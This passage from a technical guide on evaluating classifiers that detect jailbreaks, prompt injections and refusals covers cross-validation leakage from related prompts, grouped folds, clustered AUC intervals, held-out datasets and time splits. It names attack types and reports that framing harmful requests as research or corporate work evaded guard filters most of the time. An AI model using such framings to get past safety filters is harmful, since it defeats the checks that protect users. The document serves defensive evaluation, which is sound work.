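Suppose the classifier ranks a harmful prompt above 98% of benign ones if it has trained on a related prompt, and above 80% if it has not (invented figures). With groups of 20 related prompts, practically every test prompt has a related one in training under any of these methods, so they all give an AUC of about 0.98. With pairs, the estimate rises with the number of folds, from 0.89 for two-fold to 0.94 for five-fold, 0.96 for ten-fold and 0.98 for leave-one-out. A developer could easily mistake this rise for the benefit of larger training sets, but the AUC on unrelated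 prompts is 0.80 throughout.

Repeating K-fold cross-validation does not correct this error, because each new shuffle holds out some of a prompt's relatives with it and leaves the rest in the training set, and the average number left is the same. A hundred repetitions reduce the split noise around the AUC estimate of 0.98, so the estimate looks more reliable but is still wrong.

Checking for identical texts can miss related prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) mixes nine jailbreak datasets, splits them at random and uses MD5 hashes to confirm that no text appears on both sides of the split. An MD5 hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing one character gives a completely different code, so the check cannot detect that two different prompts were built from the same template.

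The clearest measurement of how much near-duplicates inflate accuracy comes from classifiers that recognise malware from images of its code. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) compares ordinary splits with splits free of near-duplicates. Without near-duplicates, accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points on the four datasets with substantial leakage and by no measurable amount on the other two. In ordinary splits, the classifiers correctly labelled 94.1% to 100% of the test images that had a near-duplicate in training.

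Akhi's results for prompt injection show a larger gap, but leakage is not its only cause. The classifier scored 100% on the random split and 75.5% on a test set that included three types of attack absent from training. Adding only 24 examples of two of those types raised the score on one part of the test data from 66.7% to 96.5%, so most of the gap seems to come from the new types of attack. The result also shows that a classifier may need only a few related prompts, which is why cutting their number from 19 to 17 has so little effect.

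### Grouped K-fold and leave-one-group-out

Grouped K-fold keeps all the members of a group in the same fold, so no test prompt has a relative in training. It works as follows:

1. Label every example, harmful or benign, with its group: the template, request, writer, conversation or prompt it came from.
2. Merge groups that overlap. If prompts A and B share a template, and B and C share a writer, then all three belong together.
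3. Assign whole groups to K folds, keeping the size and class balance of the folds as even as possible.
4. For each fold, train on the other folds. Any further splits of those folds, made to choose a layer, penalty or threshold, must also keep groups together.
5. Score the held-out fold, compute its AUC and average the K results.

With 50 templates and ten folds, each fold contains five templates and each classifier trains on the other 45. Leave-one-group-out makes each template its own fold, so it requires 50 fits on 49 templates each. When folds are grouped by template, adding folds increases the training data without adding prompts that share a template with the test prompts.

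The benign examples need group labels as well. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which distinguishes human writing from machine-written versions of it, puts each author's texts and the four matching sets of machine-written texts in the same fold. A red-team developer can do the same with harmful prompts and the harmless counterparts written to match them.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, run five-fold cross-validation on a detector of prompt attacks, both with and without grouping, and treat the drop in F1 under grouping as a measure of leakage. An earlier version of their test used scikit-learn's *GroupKFold*, which ignores class balance, so the drop reflected uneven folds as well as leakage. They then switched to *StratifiedGroupKFold*, which balances the classes as far as the groups allow. Their headline results still come from the ungrouped run, although the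 grouped result is better suited to claims about unfamiliar attacks.

Leave-one-group-out results are worth reporting for each group alongside the average. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) holds out one type of jailbreak at a time. Detection fell most for appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. Part of the variation came from the size of the training set, which was smallest when character role-play, the most common type, was held out.

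Grouping is harder when two kinds of relation cross. If every worker uses many templates and many workers use each template, step 2 merges the whole dataset into one group. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) notes more generally that leaving out whole groups works only for particular patterns of correlation. One solution is to hold out some workers and some templates, test on prompts that belong to both a held-out worker and a held-out template, and discard prompts that belong to only one. This can lose much of the data, so many developers will have to group by the relation that matters more.

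### Finding groups by near-duplicate search

Records of each prompt's template, writer and conversation are the best basis for grouping related prompts, but public datasets often lack them. A developer then has to search for near-duplicates.

Goehausen and Sousa break each prompt into shingles, which are all its overlapping five-character strings. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together. Comparing every pair is slow for a large dataset, so they use MinHash, which applies a set of random hash functions to each prompt's shingles and keeps the smallest value from each function. The probability that two prompts have the same smallest value under any one function equals their Jaccard similarity. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts these summaries so that only likely matches need comparing. They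 group prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, along with prompts linked through a chain of such matches.

A threshold of 0.8 can miss prompts built from the same template. Suppose two prompts share a 400-character template and end with different 60-character requests. Ignoring chance repeats, they share 396 shingles and each has 60 of its own, so their similarity is 396/516, or 0.77. An 800-character template would raise the similarity to 0.87. Comparing the first 50 or 150 characters, as Akhi and *JailbreaksOverTime* do, would match both pairs, but it misses pairs whose requests come before the template.

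There is no universal similarity threshold. Golchin and Wetter used the mathematics problems as a reference, and a developer can do the same with unrelated prompts, lowering the threshold until they begin to match one another. The largest groups are worth checking by hand, since a few accidental matches can link hundreds of unrelated prompts.

Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that shingles cannot link a prompt to a translation, an encoded version or a thorough paraphrase. They plan to add embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how well embedding similarity identifies problems with the same meaning. Among the most similar pairs in its search, the share of true duplicates rose from near zero at the lowest similarities to between 60% and 85% above a similarity of 0.8. Some matches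 will therefore be false, but wrongly merging two small groups does far less harm than putting a prompt and its paraphrase in different groups.

The same search can check the finished split. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of filters for image generators, kept each prompt and its five dialect paraphrases together. The highest similarity between a training prompt and a test prompt, measured on five-item sequences, was then 0.68, and only one pair reached it.

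### Groups with only one class

Leave-one-group-out gives no AUC for a template that produces only harmful prompts, because the held-out group has no benign scores. The simplest remedy is to divide the benign prompts into folds and hold out one benign fold with each harmful template. Holding out every combination of a template and a benign fold gives the grouped form of paired K-fold. With 50 templates and ten benign folds, this takes 500 fits and compares every harmful-benign pair once. If a group contains both classes, none of its examples can be in the training set when any of them is in the test set.

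Pooling scores from separate fits is a poor alternative because removing whole groups increases the distributional bias described earlier. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, leave-one-out lowers the scores of harmful prompts relative to benign ones by about 0.002 in log-odds, and removing groups of 20 increases this difference to 0.04. With 40 harmful prompts from four templates, removing one template contributes 0.29 by itself.

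When every group contains both classes, leave-one-group-out gives an AUC for each group, but the average of these is not the ordinary AUC. *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve* (Michael and Tian) distinguishes the population AUC, which compares examples across the whole population, from the personalized AUC, which compares them within each group.

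Suppose template A produced 18 harmful and 2 benign prompts, and template B produced 2 harmful and 18 benign ones. A filter that recognises only the template scores every A prompt 0.9 and every B prompt 0.1. Of the 400 harmful-benign pairs, it scores the harmful prompt higher in 324, the same in 72 and lower in 4, so the population AUC is 0.90. Within each template every pair ties, so the personalized AUC is 0.5. Michael and Tian show that the personalized AUC can also be higher than the population AUC, when a filter ranks prompts well within each group but the groups' scores start from very different levels.

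A filter with a single threshold has to handle all templates at once, so the population AUC describes how well it ranks replies in use. The personalized AUC is also useful, especially for a refusal detector. When a prompt has both refusals and other replies, comparing their scores shows whether the detector responds to the refusal itself or only to the prompt's subject.

### When the same templates will return

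Grouped K-fold estimates performance on groups that the classifier has not seen. If deployment brings the same templates back, that estimate is too low.

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, give the general condition. Apart from the effect of smaller training sets, cross-validation is unbiased if a held-out example and its training set have the same joint distribution as a future example and the deployed classifier's training data. The examples do not have to be independent.

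Rabinowicz and Rosset prove this for squared error, and Yuval and Rosset extend it to any loss. The proof relies only on the fact that quantities with the same distribution have the same average, so it also applies to an AUC in which one classifier scores both members of each pair. A random split meets this same-distribution condition when future examples come from the same groups as the training data, and grouped K-fold meets it when they come from new groups.

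*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 time-series datasets, checked whether each published split suited its task. If a classifier has to recognise a hand movement in new people, all of a person's recordings must be in the training set or all in the test set. A classifier that has to recognise known people must be tested on new recordings of the people in the training set. The published split broke the rule that applied in 24 of the datasets, and developers made both kinds of mistake.

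Real traffic is usually a mixture of familiar and new templates. For a given classifier and benign population, the AUC is an average over harmful prompts, so the two parts combine in proportion:

$$A=p\,A_{\text{familiar}}+(1-p)\,A_{\text{new}},$$

where $p$ is the share of future harmful prompts that come from familiar templates. With the invented AUCs of 0.98 and 0.80, and $p=0.7$, the result is 0.93. A developer can estimate the first AUC with a random split and the second with a grouped one, then report both along with the assumed $p$. Matching recent attacks against the training templates gives an idea of $p$, but attacks that the filter blocked are a biased sample, because it catches familiar templates more often.

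Yuval and Rosset offer a correction that keeps the random split. At a given threshold, let $w$ be the covariance between the label and the held-out decision (1 for harmful or "block", 0 otherwise) minus the same covariance for future examples. The corrected rates are

$$\mathrm{TPR}_c=\mathrm{TPR}-\frac{n}{n_1}\,w,\qquad \mathrm{FPR}_c=\mathrm{FPR}+\frac{n}{n_0}\,w.$$

With 500 examples of each class and $w=0.02$, the correction lowers a true positive rate of 0.90 to 0.86 and raises a false positive rate of 0.10 to 0.14. Repeating it at every threshold gives a corrected ROC curve and AUC. To estimate $w$, the developer fits a statistical model in which each group shifts the probability of a harmful label. The developer then simulates many sets of labels from this model and retrains the classifier on each set.

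However, the model assumes that the inputs are independent and only the labels share a group effect. This could hold for prompts labelled by the same strict or lenient annotator, but not for prompts built from the same template, because their texts are alike. Grouped K-fold is safer for those prompts.

### How much information related prompts carry

Grouped folds keep prompts related to the test prompts out of the training set, but the test prompts are still related to one another. An ordinary confidence interval for the AUC assumes they are independent, so it is too narrow.

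For a simple average, such as the detection rate of a fixed filter, the correction is well known. Suppose all groups have $m$ members and the results of any two members of a group have correlation $r$. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent examples by a factor called the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\,r.$$

With $m=20$ and $r=0.3$, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 prompts therefore carry as much information as about 149 independent ones (1,000/6.7), and the interval should be √6.7 ≈ 2.6 times as wide. If $r$ were 1, they would be equivalent to only 50 independent prompts, one per template.

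Adding more prompts from the same templates raises the effective number of prompts only slightly. With 100 prompts from each of the 50 templates, it rises from 149 to 163, and it can never exceed 50/0.3, or 167. With 1,000 prompts from 100 templates, it is 270.

If groups differ in size, $m$ becomes the average group size weighted by the number of examples in each group, $\sum m_g^2/\sum m_g$. In the data of Ganguli and colleagues, this average is about 500 if the 50 most prolific workers each contributed the same number of attacks and the remaining workers also contributed equally among themselves. Even a correlation of 0.05 between attacks by the same worker would reduce the 38,961 attacks to the equivalent of about 1,500 independent ones.

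The design effect is only a rough guide for an AUC, because an AUC is computed from two samples, harmful and benign, whose group sizes and correlations can differ. Each harmful prompt outscores some share of the benign prompts, and the relevant $r$ is the correlation between these shares for related harmful prompts. This can differ from the correlation between their scores. Suppose only the harmful prompts are related, with a design effect of 6.7, and that the two classes would otherwise contribute equally to the variance. The standard error then grows by a factor of √((6.7 + 1)/2), or 1.96, instead of 2.6. An ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the correlation, would contain its target about 68% of the time.

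### A variance formula for grouped data

Obuchowski (1997) extended DeLong's formula to groups of any size and composition. The code in *R/doAUCcluster.R* implements it as follows. Like DeLong's formula, it starts from each example's share of correct rankings against the other class. Suppose group $g$ contains $a_g$ harmful and $b_g$ benign examples, and its shares add up to $X_g$ for the harmful ones and $Y_g$ for the benign ones. Let

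$$U_g=X_g-a_g\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}},\qquad W_g=Y_g-b_g\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}.$$

A large positive $U_g$ means that the group's harmful examples are easier to detect than average. If $G$ is the number of groups, $G_1$ the number with any harmful examples and $G_0$ the number with any benign ones, the variance is

$$\frac{G_1}{G_1-1}\frac{\sum_g U_g^2}{n_1^2}+\frac{G_0}{G_0-1}\frac{\sum_g W_g^2}{n_0^2}+\frac{2G}{G-1}\frac{\sum_g U_gW_g}{n_1n_0}.$$

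If every group has a single member, this is DeLong's formula. If all 20 prompts from each template have the same share, the first term is the same as for 50 independent prompts. Groups with only one class are not a problem, because the sum for the missing class is zero. According to Michael and Tian, the target is the population AUC.

The third term can be negative. If a template raises the scores of both its harmful and its benign prompts, the harmful ones become easier to detect and the benign ones harder to recognize as benign. These effects partly cancel, so the AUC varies less than it would if the template had produced only harmful prompts.

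Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* analyzes 65 arteries, 29 of them diseased, from 36 patients. For one reader of the scans, the AUC was 0.984. The three terms are 0.000045, 0.000062 and 0.000010, so the standard error is √0.000117, or 0.0108, and the 95% interval runs from 0.963 to 1.005. To keep the upper limit below 1, *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (Bay, Glynn and colleagues, 2023) transforms the AUC as in the log-odds remedy, but uses $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$ instead of the log-odds. The standard error on that scale is the original one divided by the normal density at $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$. For the arteries, this gives an interval of 0.947 to 0.996.

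Bay and colleagues also simulated strongly correlated scores for eyes grouped by person, with people grouped by family. In their first set of simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true AUC 93.5% of the time with Obuchowski's method, 93.8% with DeLong's and 95.1% with their own, which models both levels of grouping. DeLong's formula probably did well because the simulation assigned disease to each eye independently, so most families had both healthy and diseased eyes and family effects largely cancelled. Red-team data seldom have this balance, since a jailbreak template usually produces only harmful prompts.

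Another approach is to resample whole groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) resamples patients, keeping all of each patient's images together. For the 50 templates, the developer draws 50 with replacement, takes all their held-out scores, resamples the benign groups in the same way and recomputes the AUC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the AUCs form the interval. Goehausen and Sousa instead resample single prompts, with 10,000 repetitions. That many repetitions make the ends of the interval stable, but the interval is still too narrow if the dataset contains many near-duplicates.

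Obuchowski's formula and resampling held-out scores both leave out the training effects, as DeLong's formula does. Rerunning the whole cross-validation on each resample would include them, if all copies of a group go into the same fold. Obuchowski's formula and resampling also need a reasonable number of groups. Prompts from only five writers give very little information about how much writers differ, so recruiting more writers would help more than any formula.

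These wider intervals apply when future attackers will draw their templates from the same broad population as the 50 in the dataset. If prompts in deployment will use only those 50 templates, in the same proportions, differences between templates add no uncertainty. An interval that assumes independent prompts is then wide enough, and usually a little too wide.

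## Prompts from sources the classifier has not seen

Grouped folds keep prompts related to the test prompts out of training, but the training and test prompts still come from the same sources, meaning the datasets, campaigns or periods from which examples were collected. Once deployed, a classifier receives attacks invented after its training and prompts from users who write nothing like a red team. These prompts follow a different distribution from the labelled examples, so cross-validation usually overestimates the classifier's AUC on them.

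### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this error for probes that detect malicious prompts. The data are 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some datasets contain jailbreaks or direct requests for harmful content. Others contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, document or tool output to take control of an AI agent. The benign prompts include office emails and ordinary questions to chatbots. Each probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the end of the user's message.

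Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared it with leave-one-dataset-out, which tests on each dataset in turn after training on all the others. Two datasets with the same system prompt count as one, which leaves 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with five-fold and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC was also lower with leave-one-dataset-out on the other three language models.

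| Language model | Five-fold AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Five-fold cross-validation makes the four probes look equally good, although their AUCs on unseen datasets differ by up to nine points. A separate test set does not help if it comes from the same sources. Six of the datasets have official test sets, and on these the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997.

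The loss varies greatly between datasets. For the six with official test sets, Fomin compared the Llama probe's accuracy on the test set with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The smallest drop was 1.2 points, from 97.9% to 96.7%, and the largest was 25.4 points, from 94.5% to 69.1%. On the office emails, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the probe flagged about one harmless email in six.

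Knowing the type of attack does not make the result much easier to predict. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The Llama probe also caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer should therefore report the result for each held-out source as well as the average.

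### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. A probe can score well on these in ordinary cross-validation by identifying a prompt's source, for instance by learning that anything formatted like an Enron office email is benign.

To test whether the activations contain enough information for this, Fomin trained another classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the Llama probe, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a longer list of mostly inactive features. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

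This shows only that a probe could use the dataset's identity. To test whether it does, Fomin removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset and retrained the probe. If those directions carried no useful information about attacks, accuracy on unseen datasets should have risen. It fell by 1.75 points overall, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. Detection of LLMail's email injections rose by 21.4 points, but detection of InjecAgent's tool injections fell by 34.4 points. Fomin concludes that the information that identifies datasets partly overlaps with the information that identifies attacks, so a developer cannot remove one without losing some of the other.

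Removing directions was one of seven remedies that Fomin tried, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the probe so that a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by one over the dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by one over the square root of that size | −0.5 |
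| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Setting 22 dataset-dependent features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies comes close to recovering the loss. Fomin did not search the settings exhaustively, and the first remedy's results were unstable across training runs, so a better-tuned version might recover more.

The threshold that gave the highest F1 also varied by source, from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of the benign prompts in one dataset and 17.4% in another. A threshold that blocks 1% of the benign prompts in the labelled data may therefore block a far larger share of those from a new source, even if the AUC does not drop.

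### How much of the gap is real

A dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the held-out scores from all 17 fits. The dataset sizes imply that about 98% of the harmful-benign pairs in the pooled AUC compare scores from two different classifiers. This raises the same concern as pooled leave-one-out, although this is an inference that Fomin does not test.

For two of the larger datasets, one malicious and one benign, distributional bias could lower the harmful prompts' scores by about 0.43 in log-odds relative to the benign ones. Fomin's probes used balanced class weights, which largely remove this effect by giving the two classes equal total weight in every fit.

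The pooled AUC could still be too low because it compares scores from probes trained on different data. Without the Enron emails, most of the emails in the training data contain attacks, so the probe may learn to give emails high scores. Without LLMail, a larger share of the training emails are harmless, so the probe may give emails lower scores. The pooled AUC would then compare an Enron email that scored too high with an LLMail attack that scored too low. A deployed probe would score both with the same weights, so it might rank them better than the pooled AUC suggests.

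Fomin found a gap without comparing different classifiers. On five datasets that contain both classes, accuracy was 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out than under five-fold cross-validation, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. These figures exclude a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. Fomin also reports a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the probe's 63.1% accuracy on BIPIA limits the combined gap to at most about 21 points.

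Accuracy has a different weakness. It can fall when all the scores shift relative to the threshold, even if their order stays the same. The AUC within a single dataset avoids both problems. It ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six mixed datasets under leave-one-dataset-out, but Fomin does not give the matching five-fold figures. Performance therefore clearly drops on new sources, but the 8.4 points for Llama are only a rough measure of how far the AUC drops.

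Some of that drop may also come from related prompts. Fomin's five folds are stratified but not grouped, and some of the datasets combine a limited set of attack instructions with many documents, so near-copies of a test prompt can appear in the training folds. Holding out a whole dataset removes those near-copies from training along with the rest of the source. Running grouped K-fold on the same data would show how much of the drop comes from losing the near-copies and how much from the unseen source.

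Leave-one-dataset-out can also be too optimistic, because one dataset may closely resemble another. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Some benign prompts also appear in more than one of the benign datasets, so holding out one dataset can leave some of its prompts in the training data.

A developer can get an AUC without pooling by using paired K-fold with sources in place of folds. For Fomin's 17 datasets, this would take 117 different fits, which is feasible for a probe. Averaging the AUCs over all pairs of sources gives each pair equal weight, so a dataset of 10,000 prompts does not dominate one of 400.

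### Public prompts and newly written ones

Even an existing filter needs testing on prompts from a new source. Qwen3Guard-8B was 57 percentage points less accurate on the 145 prompts that Young wrote than on the 1,300 public ones. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, a filter from IBM, fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These comparisons change both the prompts and the share of them that are benign, which is about 38% in the public set and 7% in the new one. A filter that passes nearly everything gets most benign prompts right, so its accuracy falls when a smaller share of the prompts is benign. The middle column below estimates what each filter's accuracy on the new set would be if it handled harmful and benign prompts as well as it did in the public set.

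| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts, expected from the class mix | New prompts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 91% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 85% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 83% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 59% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 51% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 27% | 24.8% |

The class mix explains nearly all of the 26-point drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B and none of the drop for Qwen3Guard. AUC would have avoided this problem because it does not depend on the proportion of harmful prompts.

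The small gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is little reason to choose it, since a filter that blocked prompts by coin toss would score about 50% on both sets and have no gap. Still, the three filters with the highest accuracy on public prompts all did worse on the new ones than two filters that had been much less accurate on the public prompts, so public results would have been a poor basis for choosing a filter for these attacks.

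Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set, much smaller than the drop for Qwen3Guard. That margin assumes the prompts are independent, but they are related. Of these prompts, 47 present the harmful request as research and another 28 present it as corporate work, where the filters' average error rate was 96.8%. The uncertainty about new attacks in general is therefore larger, especially since one study's authors wrote all the prompts and may have favoured styles they expected to succeed.

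### Splitting by date

With random folds, a classifier can train on December's attacks and score attacks from the previous March. A time-ordered split trains only on examples older than the test examples. A developer with several months of data can train on the first month and test on the second, then train on the first two and test on the third, and so on.

*JailbreaksOverTime* uses about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. A fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter language model, trained on the first month, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later. Without retraining, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test period at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 99.7% for a detector retrained every week.

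After an initial month of human labels, weekly retraining worked just as well when the detector's own predictions replaced human labels for the new prompts. With only one initial week of human labels, the detector retrained on its own predictions caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, while the one retrained with human labels still caught 99.8%.

The drop over time is much smaller than the drop on Fomin's unseen datasets, probably in part because of how the researchers built the data. They simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten a day from 76 templates on a website, favouring those with many votes or a recent rise in votes, so popular templates kept recurring for months. The benign prompts came from a separate collection of chatbot conversations that supplied only 54 of the jailbreaks, so the detector may also have learned to tell the collections apart.

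A new method of attack caused a much sharper drop. The researchers tested the weekly retrained detector on prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that search automatically for text that gets past a model's refusals. The dataset contained no attacks from either program. The detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts.

The gap between training and test dates should match how long the team will use the filter before retraining it. A team that retrains every week should test on the following week, and one that leaves a filter unchanged for a year needs to test on prompts from many months later. A time-ordered split keeps old templates in the test data if attackers were still using them, so the result reflects the real mixture of familiar and new templates in that period. However, prompts from the same period are not independent, and three test months give only a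 rough estimate of how much performance varies from month to month. Reporting each month separately is better than giving only an average.

### Refusal detectors on replies from other models

Replies from another language model are a new source for a refusal detector, because models phrase their refusals differently. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) trained a detector on replies from Qwen and used it unchanged on replies from other models, but warned that it might be less sensitive to their wording. If the detector misses many of one model's refusals, that model will appear to refuse less often than it does. A developer can check for this by holding out all the replies from one model and training on the rest.

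Park, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, for a measure that does not use the text of the replies. At each step of a reply, they compare the scores the model gives to words typical of compliance with those it gives to words typical of refusal. The same difference in scores means different things on Qwen and Llama, so they calibrate it separately for each model.

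*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four published classifiers of harmful replies on the output of four language models under five kinds of attack, using 6,642 human labels. The labellers judged whether the model had complied with the request, not whether the instructions it gave would work, so the task is close to refusal detection. Accuracy was often near 50%. For requests without an added attack, one classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another classifier's AUC on Llama's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks.

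These figures are too pessimistic for ordinary use. The researchers labelled only replies that another classifier had marked as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Even a good classifier would do worse on the remaining replies than on a random sample. The variation between models is more informative than the overall level, although the filtering may have left harder replies from some models than from others.

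Detectors can do well when the replies are clearer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the filter WildGuard with three human annotators on replies to 450 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal. WildGuard's labels matched the annotators' on 96.3% of the replies that all three labeled the same way, and matched the majority label on 89.5% of all replies. Many of the disputed replies stated a limitation and then gave partial help.

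Searching for fixed phrases such as "I'm sorry" is a less reliable way to detect refusals than using a language-model filter. In a test on 50 labelled replies, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the phrase search caught 36% of refusals and the filter caught 84%. The phrase search did not mislabel any other replies as refusals in that small sample, so its errors would all make a model appear to refuse less often than it did.

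### Weighting examples to match deployment

If the labelled data contain the right kinds of prompts in the wrong proportions, a developer can correct the estimate by giving some examples more weight. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, work out how to do this under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. The weight of an example $x$ is

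$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{deployment}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)},$$

so a prompt that is three times as common in deployment as in the data counts three times. For a measure that scores one example at a time, importance-weighted leave-one-out is

$$\widehat R=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}r(x_j)\,\ell\big(y_j,h_{-j}(x_j)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $h_{-j}$ is the classifier trained without example $j$. In the expected value, multiplying by $r(x)$ replaces $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ with $p_{\text{deployment}}(x)$. The estimate is therefore unbiased for the deployment performance of a classifier trained on $n-1$ examples, whatever the classifier or loss.

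An AUC needs a weight for each member of the pair. If $\psi_{ij}$ is the result of comparing harmful example $x_i$ with benign example $z_j$ under a classifier that trained on neither, the weighted estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_w=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}r(x_i)\,r(z_j)\,\psi_{ij}}{\sum_i r(x_i)\,\sum_j r(z_j)}.$$

Suppose 80 of 100 harmful prompts are direct requests and 20 are role-play, but role-play makes up 60% of harmful prompts in deployment. Each direct request then has a weight of 0.5 and each role-play prompt a weight of 3. If the probe ranks direct requests above 95% of benign prompts and role-play above 70%, the ordinary AUC is 0.90 and the weighted AUC is 0.80. (The benign prompts all keep a weight of 1.)

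Sugiyama and colleagues tested the method on a simple regression problem with one input, where most of the training data lay to one side of the test data. Choosing a setting of the learning method by ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.356. Weighted cross-validation reduced this to 0.077, close to the 0.069 from the best possible choice. Estimating the weights from 100 unlabelled test inputs gave similar results.

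Weighting makes the estimate noisier because it relies more on fewer examples. The effective number of examples is roughly $(\sum r)^2/\sum r^2$. In the role-play example, this is 50 instead of 100. If role-play made up 95% of harmful prompts in deployment, it would be 22, little more than the number of role-play prompts in the dataset. Some methods raise the weights to a power below 1, which reduces the variance but corrects less of the shift, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains.

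The weights are also difficult to estimate for text. A developer can train a classifier to distinguish the labelled prompts from unlabelled traffic and convert its predicted odds into weights. But if the classifier separates the two almost perfectly, as Fomin's came close to doing for public datasets, most weights will be close to zero and a few will be very large. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance of weighted estimates can rise sharply with the number of input variables, and activations contain thousands. Weights based on a few broad categories, such as language, topic and style of attack, are cruder but much more stable.

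The method also requires the labels to keep the same meaning. If a request for medical advice is labelled harmful in the data but the deployed filter's policy allows it, no weighting of the inputs will correct the estimate.

Weighting cannot correct for kinds of prompt that are absent from the data, because there are no examples to weight. Sugiyama and colleagues assume that every weight is finite and explicitly exclude regions without training samples. Suppose 10% of future harmful prompts will be in a language that the dataset does not contain, and the weighted AUC for the other 90% is 0.90. The overall AUC could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.91, and only labelled prompts in that language can narrow the range. No resampling scheme can account for people who study the filter and change their prompts to get past it, either.

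## Choosing a method for a given filter

The number of folds should be one of the last things a developer chooses. It usually changes the AUC by a point or two, while the choice between holding out single prompts and holding out whole datasets can change it by eight points or more. A sensible order is:

1. Name the prompts the filter will face, and decide whether the AUC should describe the training recipe or one finished filter. Cross-validation suits a recipe. A finished filter needs test prompts that played no part in its training.
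2. Choose the unit to hold out. If future prompts will come from new templates, hold out whole templates. If they will come from new sources, hold out whole sources.
3. Choose K and the number of repetitions, given how many fits are affordable.
4. Choose an interval that treats the same unit as the independent one.

The table applies these steps to four typical filters.

| Filter and data | Unit held out | Method | Fits | Interval |
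|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 30 harmful and 270 benign prompts | Single prompts | Leave-pair-out; paired ten-fold if settings are still open | 8,100; 100 | Nested cross-validation |
| Fine-tuned guard model, 5,000 prompts | Single prompts or templates | One test set | 1 to 3 | DeLong, or its grouped version |
| Refusal detector, 2,000 replies to 400 prompts | Prompt with all its replies | Grouped ten-fold, five repetitions | 50 | Resampling of whole prompts |
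| Jailbreak classifier, eight public datasets | Dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out, by pairs of sources | 27 | Result for each source |

### Choosing settings inside the training folds

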